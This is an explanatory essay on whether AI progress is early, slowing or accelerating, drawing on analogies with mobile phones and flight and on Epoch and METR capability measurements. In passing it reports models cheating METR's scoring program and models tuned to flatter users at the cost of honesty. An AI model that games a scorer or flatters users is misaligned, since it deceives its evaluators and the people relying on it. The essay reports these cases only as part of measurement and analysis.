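# Whether AI is still at an early stage, and how far it may yet improve

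## What does it mean to say that AI is still at an early stage?

Artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting billions of numbers. They produce text, computer code, images and, increasingly, whole pieces of office or research work. Specialists use the term "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. People disagree about whether these models are near the best AI can become or are crude first versions of something much stronger.

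A popular form of the second view comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who often tells audiences that today's AI is "the worst AI you will ever use". This is close to a truism, since nobody has to swap an old model for a worse new one, and it leaves open whether the next model will be slightly or vastly better. *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (Prospect, 2025) disputes even the truism, arguing that web search got worse over a decade because marketers learned to game it, even as the search companies' servers and algorithms improved.

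The word "early" is also ambiguous. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes two possibilities. The world may already be in the middle of a rush towards machines far beyond human ability, or AI may be an exciting young technology, as the personal computer was in its boom years. People who hold either view might call AI "early", but they would expect the next decade to go very differently.

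### How developers make and use a frontier model

Capability means what an AI system can do when people use it well, not how many people use it or how much money it earns. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that developers create capability by building a large computer, using it to pretrain a model on a huge amount of unsorted data, and then applying other techniques to bring out the model's latent abilities.

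Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and patterns of argument, because these help with prediction. Developers measure its progress by its perplexity, which falls as its predictions improve. A perplexity of four means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

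A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text and not much else. Post-training makes it useful. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Some scores come from people, and companies pay thousands of them to compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. Other scores come from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

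Developers can also use more computing after training has ended. Inference compute is the computing a finished model uses when it runs, including for any reasoning it writes out before its answer. Longer reasoning uses more of it and tends to help on hard problems. Pachocki points out that longer reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering perplexity. A company can improve its systems through pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, and trouble with one need not stop the others.

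Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and around the start of 2026 the company reported that frontier models could complete about 70% of them to the standard of industry experts. Once the best models all score near the top, a benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to tell them apart. Pachocki says the benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4. A high score also does not guarantee reliability. According to the safety report, some general-purpose models excelled at complex work but failed at counting objects.

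### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says "it's still early" may mean that the ceiling, the level that progress would approach but not pass, is far above today's level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, take this possibility seriously in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They treat human-level AI as a point partway along a continuum. They place superintelligence, which they loosely describe as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, much further along.

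A different claim is that growth has not begun to slow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2026 that progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Altman has a commercial interest in this claim. Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an outside non-profit evaluator, that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, though with wide uncertainty.

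The remaining claim is that products and habits have not caught up with what the models can already do. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) calls this gap a capability overhang and tries to measure it by counting the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT uses for each subscriber. Among people on the same paid plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many. Among active users of the paid business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. These are rough proxies, as OpenAI concedes, since a heavy user may simply have harder questions.

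Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has a similar gap in mind when he speaks of a "model overhang" and, in Campaign India's *From spectacle to systems*, of "the opening miles of a marathon". People disagree about what the gap means. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames the way people work with the tools, saying in Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) that they hand over tasks that are too small or far too big. The analyst Benedict Evans, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the companies lack a product with a clear market. If Evans is right, most people have no need for some of the unused ability, and there is less catching up to come than the usage figures suggest.

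Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a story about airliners that illustrates this. Aircraft got faster for many years before Boeing developed the 747 in the mid-1960s, and people expected supersonic travel to follow. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Faster flight was possible, so the ceiling was well above the 747's speed, but airliners had stopped getting faster, and airlines were already using the speed they had.

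The case would be different if no aircraft could ever pass the speed of sound. A few years earlier, each new model might still have been much faster than the last, with airlines using every gain at once. Growth would not have slowed, but the ceiling would be close and nobody would be behind in using the aircraft. Alternatively, speeds might already have levelled off just under that barrier while most airports still lacked runways long enough for the new jets. Then only the claim about products and habits would hold, and travellers could expect service to improve for years even though the aircraft would never get any faster.

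That last case has a counterpart in AI. Genewein and colleagues argue that today's abilities would become widely and cheaply available even if the most capable systems stopped improving, because hardware and software keep getting more efficient. On their conservative assumptions, a computing job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### Four kinds of ceiling

Supersonic airliners failed on cost and noise while physics permitted them, so it matters which ceiling a person has in mind.

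The ceiling of a method is the level that one way of building AI approaches however much computing and data its builders supply. A new method can start a fresh climb. Genewein and colleagues think it possible that the current approach will meet its "natural" limits by the end of the decade, and equally possible that it will not. A stall in one component is weaker evidence than it may look. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that on the graph Pachocki published, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years. OpenAI's models got much better in that time anyway, almost entirely through post-training and reasoning, and afterwards pretraining began to improve again. (The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that it could be.)

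Training needs chips, electricity, data and money, and a shortage of any of them can stall progress even when the method could still yield much more. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel of Stanford University's AI100 study thinks this is starting to happen with data and cost, and expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over. Progress can also stall because people are unwilling to commit the resources they have. The money for supersonic fleets existed, but too few people thought that halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was worth it.

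Some tasks have a maximum possible performance. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, and more intelligence can't improve on that. Text prediction also has a limit, because part of any text can't be predicted from what comes before it. Pachocki does not expect any model to reach zero error, and he says that nobody knows the lowest achievable error. He also expects that close to that minimum, small improvements in perplexity will go with larger gains in ability. If so, a score can level off while the capability that people care about keeps growing, so a flat score on one task is poor evidence of a limit on AI in general.

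Finally, physics limits every machine. Signals travel no faster than light, and computing uses energy and gives off heat. These constraints limit what an intelligent system could achieve in the world as well as how fast it could compute. Genewein and colleagues stress that even an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

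### "Early" and "late" on an S-curve

Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-curve. A few bacteria in a dish of nutrients barely seem to multiply at first. Then the colony doubles repeatedly until food and space run short and its size levels off. On a graph, the line starts almost flat, steepens, and then flattens again near the ceiling. The inflection point is where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. In the logistic function, the best-known S-curve, it falls exactly halfway up.

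On an S-curve, "early" means before the inflection point, with most of the climb still to come, and "late" means after it. The lower part of the curve looks much like growth with no ceiling, so an observer there cannot tell how far along it is without some independent idea of where the top is. Genewein and colleagues see a similar problem with AI that speeds up AI research. They say that frictions usually bend runaway growth in finite systems into an S-curve, but that the point at which frictions will take hold in this process, which has only just begun, is unknown.

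Each method has its own S-curve, so a field can be late on one curve and early on the next. If each new curve starts as the last one flattens, together they can produce a long period of improvement. Adoption has a separate curve. Someone who says that products have not caught up with AI's capabilities is saying that adoption is at an early stage, which could be true whether capability is about to rise sharply or has already peaked.

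### The main positions

People who disagree about whether AI is early are often talking about different curves, and some of their views are compatible.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thinks AI is in the early part of a period of rapid improvement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in September 2025, he said that general superintelligence was on course to arrive in five to ten years, or perhaps a little later. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, from June 2026, he said that little about the technical trajectory had surprised him, though his new employer, OpenAI, has a stake in his view.

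The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in September 2025, before the models of 2026 appeared, that scaling alone may bring little further improvement. He thinks other methods will be needed, and wants researchers to combine neural networks with explicit rules about how the world works, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. Prospect adds that there might be a significant pause while they master it.

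Raffel, a computer scientist, raises the possibility that AI has little useful capability left to gain. He accepts that much stronger models may be possible, but asks whether they would be worth their exponentially rising cost when existing models already handle so many everyday tasks. He suspects that a "good enough" model is much smaller than today's largest.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to have large effects, but at the pace of earlier technologies. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into successive stages: a method such as the language model, products such as an AI code editor, early adoption, and the adaptation of everything around them. In their newsletter, also called *AI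 as Normal Technology*, the two argued in May 2026 that many "speed limits" lie between a new capability and its economic impact, including the need to reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Those limits would still apply if Ball turned out to be right about the models.

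## Is today's AI like the early mobile phone?

In February 2024, Sam Altman told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that current AI was "like that very first cell phone with the black and white screen". He said the first phones could do little besides make calls, and that it took "many decades" to get from them to the iPhone. *AI poised to change world 'like mobile phones did'* (Combs, 2024) reports that he asked for patience and promised that AI would be much better in a few years and "pretty remarkable" in ten. Business Insider's *Sam Altman compares today's ChatGPT to a 'barely useful cellphone'* (2024) adds that he admitted he had seen fewer world-changing applications than OpenAI would have liked.

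In *The tech world has a new obsession with AI*, the consultant Jonathan Goldberg paraphrases a comparison made by Jeff Bier, who chairs the organisation behind an industry conference on AI. Bier likened seeing ChatGPT to seeing the first Nokia phone in the 1990s. People had heard of mobile phones before, but this was one that many of them might want to buy. Nobody who saw it could have predicted mobile data, apps or the iPhone. Goldberg liked the comparison and took it to mean that ChatGPT was useful but unlikely to change most people's lives much for the time being. He expected the excitement to end in "a trough of doubt and despair".

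The comparison depends on which phone is meant, since about twenty years separate the first handheld phone from Bier's Nokia. The first handheld phones were bad at everything, including calls. A Nokia of the 1990s already handled calls well, and most of what came later was new uses for the phone. If AI is like the Nokia, it may already be fairly good at its first use, and the surprises will come from uses that nobody has thought of yet.

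### From car phones to smartphones

Mobile telephone service began in the United States in 1946, for cars. According to American Heritage, St Louis, the first city to get it, had six channels (later three), so customers constantly got a busy signal. Waiting lists formed wherever the service was offered, yet nobody at the time saw a mass market. The basic design then hardly changed until the 1980s. Leinster reported in *Mobile phones* (Fortune, 1984) that at the end of 1983 New York had 12 channels for more than 600 subscribers, and at least 2,000 people were waiting to join.

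In the old system, a call tied up a radio channel across a whole city. Cellular networks removed this bottleneck by dividing the city into small areas called cells, each with its own low-power antenna. Because the signals don't carry far, another cell some distance away can use the same channel for a different call. When a car drives from one cell into the next, computers transfer the call between antennas in a fraction of a second. A company that needs more capacity can split its cells into smaller ones. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, had the basic idea by 1947 and a developed system by 1971. American regulators then spent almost a decade on studies and hearings before they allowed trials, and Chicago's full service opened only in October 1983.

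Motorola engineer Martin Cooper made the first public call from a handheld mobile phone, a prototype, on 3 April 1973 in Manhattan. According to Pew Research Center, he used it to taunt a rival at Bell. Motorola unveiled the commercial version, the DynaTAC, in 1983 and sold it for $3,995. Sources usually give its weight as about 2.5 pounds (1.1 kg) and its talk time as half an hour from a ten-hour charge, although the trade paper RCR Wireless News gives one pound and an hour. By 1996, Motorola had a folding phone, the StarTAC, that weighed a little over three ounces.

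Almost everyone underestimated how many people would want a mobile phone. In the best-known version of the story, AT&T hired the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 to estimate the number of American subscribers in 2000. McKinsey predicted 900,000, and the real number was 109 million. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* adds that McKinsey thought the technology was not worth pursuing. The newsletter So What? tells the same story about the world market, which would make the error far larger.

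The company history *McCaw/AT&T History* is a firmer source for the number and does not mention McKinsey. It says that in 1981 Craig McCaw, who ran a modest cable television business, came across the forecast of 900,000 in a document AT&T had filed with the federal regulator. McKinsey may well have produced the figure for AT&T, but it is safest to describe it as AT&T's own published projection.

To McCaw, 900,000 customers looked like a fortune. He applied for licences when they cost $4.50 per resident of the area, and persuaded banks to lend against them by projecting his income from AT&T's data. In 1989 he paid $350 per resident for control of a competitor. AT&T had given up its cellular business when the government broke the company up, and it returned to the business in 1994 by merging with McCaw's company in an $11.5 billion deal.

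Other forecasts were no better. In 1980 Motorola projected a total of 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000, according to an old trade magazine that Time found. In early 1984 a marketing director at one telephone company predicted more than two million subscribers by the end of the century, which RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008) recalls sounded boastful. The actual figure for 2000 was 97 million by that paper's count and 109 million by the regulator's. Forecasts did not improve much with experience. Arthur D. Little (1992), another consultancy, expected 30 million cellular units in North America by 2002, but the United States alone had passed 60 million by about 1998. In late 1993, according to RCR Wireless News, people in the industry were joking about the early forecasts while publishing new ones that were just as far off.

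According to Time, the forecasts were wrong because the forecasters failed to see how far mass production would cut prices, or how much competition would follow the break-up of AT&T. Motorola understood the phone itself better than anyone, but it misjudged the market.

Mobile phone growth eventually slowed. In the early 2000s, as the share of Americans with a mobile phone neared half, subscriber growth halved. Smartphone growth later slowed too, when each year's model differed less from the last and people kept their phones longer.

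People on both sides can cite this history. Those who think AI is early can point to the DynaTAC and the badly wrong forecasts, while those who think it is late can point to the smartphone, a wonderful device that has changed little for years. The car phone fits neither view well, because it was crude and had an enormous future ahead of it, yet it barely improved for nearly forty years.

### Testing the comparison

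People who make this comparison argue that AI is crude today, as mobile phones once were, and that it will probably improve enormously, as phones did. Each step of this argument needs some care.

When Altman compared AI to a crude early mobile phone, he was talking about the models of early 2024. Two years later, frontier models were matching industry experts on most of the tasks in GDPval. If the 2024 models were like the first phone, today's might be like the StarTAC or already like the iPhone. The comparison can't settle which, because there is no way to convert years of phone development into years of AI development.

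The next problem is hindsight. People compare AI with mobile phones, rather than with supersonic airliners, because mobile phones succeeded. They also tend to forget the phone's bad years. The Spectator (2000) called the mobile internet "a total disappointment" and described WAP phones, an early attempt to put the internet on a handset, as a disaster. The mobile internet recovered, but many crude products lead to nothing, and someone trying a WAP phone in 2000 could not have told from its crudeness whether it was the start of something huge or just a bad product.

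The fact that a technology is at an early stage can be a poor guide to how soon it will improve. A driver in St Louis in 1950 would have been right to say that mobile telephony was in its infancy, but he would have waited more than thirty years for a better service, because the existing method had reached its limits and its replacement needed a different kind of network. Gary Marcus has similar doubts about scaling in AI, where the current method may also reach its limits and further progress may need a different approach.

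The comparison also treats the phone and everything around it as one thing, though much of what made phones useful had little to do with the handset. McCaw's company introduced automatic roaming across North America in 1990, so that a phone from one city would work in another. In 1998 AT&T changed its pricing, introducing a national plan with a flat fee and no extra charges for roaming or long distance, and its subscriber numbers rose by more than 50%. The famous gap between 900,000 and 109 million therefore reflects adoption and is poor evidence of how capable any technology will become. It does support the claim that a useful technology can spread much further than experts expect.

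The DynaTAC looks early because we have seen the iPhone. Nobody has seen AI's equivalent of the iPhone, so we can't measure how far today's AI is from it. Phone makers in 1984 also had an unusually clear idea of how to improve their product, which was to make it smaller, cheaper and longer-lasting. Cooper predicted then that portable phones would cost as little as $1,000 within five years. He could count on the chips inside to keep shrinking, which they did through a succession of methods, each with its own S-curve. AI developers also have trends to extrapolate, but they don't agree on what the finished product will look like.

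The sound quality of phone calls reached a limit, since a call can't sound clearer than a conversation in the same room. But phones kept getting more valuable because they also became cameras, maps and music players. This suggests watching for new kinds of work that AI can do, as well as for higher scores on the old kinds. A model that has stopped improving at drafting letters may still be getting better at running a laboratory, which would show that the field had much further to go.

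### Dial-up and powered flight

Some people prefer to compare AI with the early internet. Dial-up connections are an example of a method with a limit. Modems that sent data as sound over an ordinary telephone line got steadily faster until the late 1990s, when they levelled off at 56 kilobits per second. The internet kept getting faster because broadband carried data in a different way. A home user in 1998 could have correctly believed both that modems were near their limit and that the internet was at an early stage.

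In his 2026 essay *How Big Is AI?*, Jakob Nielsen argues that mobile phones are too small a comparison for AI, because they mostly put the existing internet in people's pockets. He considers the internet a closer comparison, though he thinks it understates AI where the bottleneck is thinking and overstates it where the bottleneck is trust, law, physical construction or institutional inertia. By his count, the commercial web is about 33 years old, and online shopping and advertising came to $7.7 trillion in 2025. Commercial generative AI is about four years old, and he puts AI spending in 2026 at $2.5 trillion, which he takes as a sign of how fast AI is catching up.

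Nielsen says he is "highly confident" that AI will have more than ten times the internet's impact, but comparing these figures can't establish nearly that much. Most of the $7.7 trillion is the price of goods that people bought online, many of which they would otherwise have bought in a shop. The $2.5 trillion is what companies and others are spending on AI, much of it in the hope of later returns. Nielsen himself concedes that the two figures measure different things.

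In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in 2020, before ChatGPT, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used powered flight to argue for a limit. He compared AI research from 1956 onwards to getting people into the air in balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, then supplied the equivalent of an engine light and strong enough for an aeroplane. Brooks expected enormous consequences, and he expected the technology to get much better and change radically along the way, just as no modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903.

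But Brooks compared reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Aeroplanes can improve for a hundred years without getting there, because wings and propellers need air. Rockets work on other principles, and somebody had to invent them separately. He added that we don't know how deep AI's "gravity well" is. On a planet several times the size of Earth, chemical rockets might never reach orbit, and two hundred years ago nobody could have worked out whether they would be enough on Earth. He argued that nobody can estimate how long human-level AI will take, because nobody knows what it will require.

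This argument is clearer than the one about phones because it allows for decades of rapid progress while denying that progress of this kind leads to human-level intelligence. Its weakness is that Brooks assumes the current approach cannot reach human-level intelligence, which the Moon represents. The analogy illustrates this belief but does not support it. Brooks acknowledges that he held the belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards.

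A reader who commented on the essay raised the good objection that between the Earth and the Moon there is only empty space, whereas between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI there should be many useful systems with some of the abilities of a mind. Progress since then has fit this view quite well, as models have picked up one ability after another. That is a reason to question whether current methods will reach a limit before human-level AI, though they still could. Brooks's point that we don't know how much progress is left applies to optimists and pessimists alike.

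Airliner speed levelled off around the time of the Boeing 747, but airliners kept improving in other ways. They became safer and used less fuel per passenger, and far more people could afford to fly. Whether aviation seemed finished or just getting going depended on whether people judged it by speed or by the number of passengers.

### "The worst AI you will ever use"

Ethan Mollick's slogan doesn't rely on an analogy. The quality of the best available model is a running maximum, the highest value so far in a series, so it can't fall as long as every model stays available after its release.

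The slogan that today's AI is the worst you will ever need to use would be true even if AI never improved. If no company released a better model after today, the best available model would remain as good as it is now, and nobody would have to use a worse one. The slogan is also true of today's hammers, so it doesn't show that a technology is about to transform the economy. It is consistent with slow progress, fast progress and none, so it can't serve as evidence for any of them.

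Altman made a stronger version of this claim. He told Stanford students in 2024 that GPT-4 was the dumbest model they would ever have to use again, "by a lot" (Stanford eCorner, *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?*, 2024). The words "by a lot" make this a forecast rather than a truism, because the gap could have turned out to be small. The Decoder quotes him as adding that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, that GPT-6 would be a lot smarter again, and that "we are not near the top of this curve". He was right that OpenAI's later models would improve greatly on GPT-4, but that is only weak evidence about how much further AI can improve.

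Even the guarantee depends on conditions that may not hold. Most people use models that run on a company's computers, and the company can withdraw or change an old model. Prospect describes two ways this could make things worse. Developers adjust their models partly on feedback from users, who tend to prefer answers that flatter them or confirm their beliefs. This can produce a model that people enjoy more but that is wrong more often. Owners may also have their own aims. When Elon Musk's chatbot Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk objected, and by the next day its answer was low fertility rates, which is his own view.

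These cases show that "worst" has more than one meaning, though not that AI is getting worse overall. The same update can make a model better at mathematics and less honest with its users, and a record of the best test score so far would show only the improvement in mathematics.

### What larger samples show

We can't learn how often trends continue from one hand-picked technology, so it makes sense to look at many. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the cost histories of 53 technologies. They assumed that each technology's cost falls by a roughly steady percentage a year, with random shocks that push it permanently up or down. They tested this assumption by making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with what happened.

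The errors followed a common pattern across very different technologies. In the simplest form of their model, the spread of forecast errors (the variance, measured on the logarithm of cost) is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets accounts for new shocks, which pile up over time. The second accounts for the small error in the estimated trend, which grows with every year that the forecaster extends the trend.

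A forecast based on five past yearly changes has a typical error (the square root of the variance) of about 3.2 times K at five years and 10 times K at twenty years. With twenty past changes, the twenty-year error falls to about 6.3 times K. Extrapolation therefore works in the sense that forecasters can say how wrong they are likely to be, but long-range forecasts are poor when the record is short, as it is for modern chatbots.

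Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) later compared this kind of model with expert judgement in forecasting the costs of energy technologies. The models did better overall, but both approaches usually underestimated progress, as the phone forecasters had.

These results are an imperfect guide to AI. They concern cost, and a technology can get cheaper for decades without being able to do anything new. A technology also enters such a sample only if somebody recorded its costs for years, so the samples include few technologies that failed early. And a model that assumes a steady trend can't show that a limit is near. The samples do support the view that, without specific evidence of a limit, a trend that has held for some years is more likely to continue for a few more than to stop at once. Confidence should fall quickly beyond that.

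### Where the comparison works best

The early mobile phone is a better guide to how much more use people could get from today's AI than to how capable future AI will be. A DynaTAC bought in 1984 became more useful every year without changing, because companies put up more antennas and more of the people its owner wanted to call got phones of their own. An AI model can also become more useful without changing when an employer connects it to the right documents or reorganises a job around it. Some capabilities go unused simply because people haven't tried them. A number of OpenAI's business users, for example, had never tried the reasoning features.

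Nielsen guesses that if models never improved beyond the best of 2026, AI's impact might level off at around that of the internet, as organisations slowly adapted to what they already had. He gives no calculation for this. He is more persuasive about why adapting would take time. Companies get the full value of AI only when they redesign a whole process, and large companies and government agencies do that slowly. He also mentions that AI has an advantage phones never had, because it reaches people over an internet that already exists and can teach them how to use the technology.

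Mobile phones needed towers to carry calls, much as AI needs inference compute to produce each answer. In 1998, AT&T's flat-fee plan attracted more customers than anyone had expected, and the company had added only 6% more towers to prepare. Calls clogged the network, and in 2000 AT&T lost customers at a rate of 35%.

Catching up also comes to an end. By 2002, growth in new subscribers had fallen by half and a price war was under way, so AT&T's wireless business needed something new to sell. It chose faster "third-generation" phones that could receive colour video. That December it postponed the launch by six months and cut the number of cities from thirteen to four.

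## Is progress slowing, steady or speeding up?

Several groups try to measure directly how fast AI is improving. Capability has no natural unit, so each group measures something narrower, such as a combined score from many benchmarks, the length of the tasks that models can complete, or the share of a company's own work that AI agents finish without help. (An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself.) The results don't always agree, and some of the tests are now too easy for the newest models.

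"Steady" progress can mean a constant doubling time or, on an index that counts in points, the same number of points gained each year. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every six months, each doubling adds more hours than the last, but researchers usually call this steady exponential growth. They speak of acceleration only when the doubling time gets shorter.

### One score from many tests

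Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. It is hard to follow progress since 2023 with one benchmark, because the best models score close to the maximum on many benchmarks within a year or two. Epoch therefore uses a large table of results to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. This puts a model tested only on recent, difficult benchmarks on the same scale as an older model tested only on easy ones, because other models were tested on both.

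OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 (December 2024), scores 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. The newest models in November 2026 were GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which are level on the index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It put the later rate at about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before April 2024. Its more recent estimate, using data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose 17 points in thirteen months, or about 16 a year, which is close enough to 14 that the pace may not have changed.

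AI companies also calculate their own versions of the index. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT. METR found that Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

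An ECI point has no fixed meaning outside the index, so a rise from 140 to 150 may matter more or less to an employer than a rise from 150 to 160. The index also shares the weaknesses of its component benchmarks, most of which use tasks with clear right answers.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail at it. A "two-hour task" is one that takes a skilled person about two hours. When an AI succeeds at a task, it is usually several times faster than the person.

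METR's January 2026 version of the test contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. For most of them, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the task as quickly as possible, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model gets six attempts at every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also look for attempts that cheated the scoring program.

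METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since a task of that length gives p = 1/2. The number b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is always shorter than h.

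The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on the older version of the test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. That makes b about 0.6, which is a shallow curve. The model could do about half of tasks that take nearly five hours, but it still failed at about one in five of those that take half an hour.

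An agent's success rate can vary widely from task to task, even among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
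| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable |

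The figures up to Opus 4.5 are those METR published in January 2026. In March it corrected a calculation error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

METR found that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.6 in a year. Since 2023 the doubling time has been 131 days (about sevenfold a year), and since 2024 it has been 89 days (about seventeenfold).

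Some of this apparent acceleration came from changing the test. METR's older set of 170 tasks gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Switching to the new set raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend between the same models steeper. Both sets still show faster growth since 2024 than over the full period. A forum post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, accepted the faster pace but predicted that it would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing.

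### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that it usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. Without enough failures, the data don't constrain the upper end of the fitted curve. The January test had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of them and estimated times for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its interval stretched to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

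On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a major update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

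In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, so it makes sense that models' judgement would lag behind their coding. But these tasks have few past results to compare against, so a low score in the first year can't show how quickly models are improving.

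Another group measures the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra has nearly saturated these tasks too, but even 8 minutes is above the group's forecast for 2028.

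### Objections to the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He finds the tasks contrived and the human sample very small and biased towards METR's own peers. He also cites differences that METR lists between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the work can be. The tasks involve no colleagues or competitors, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes.

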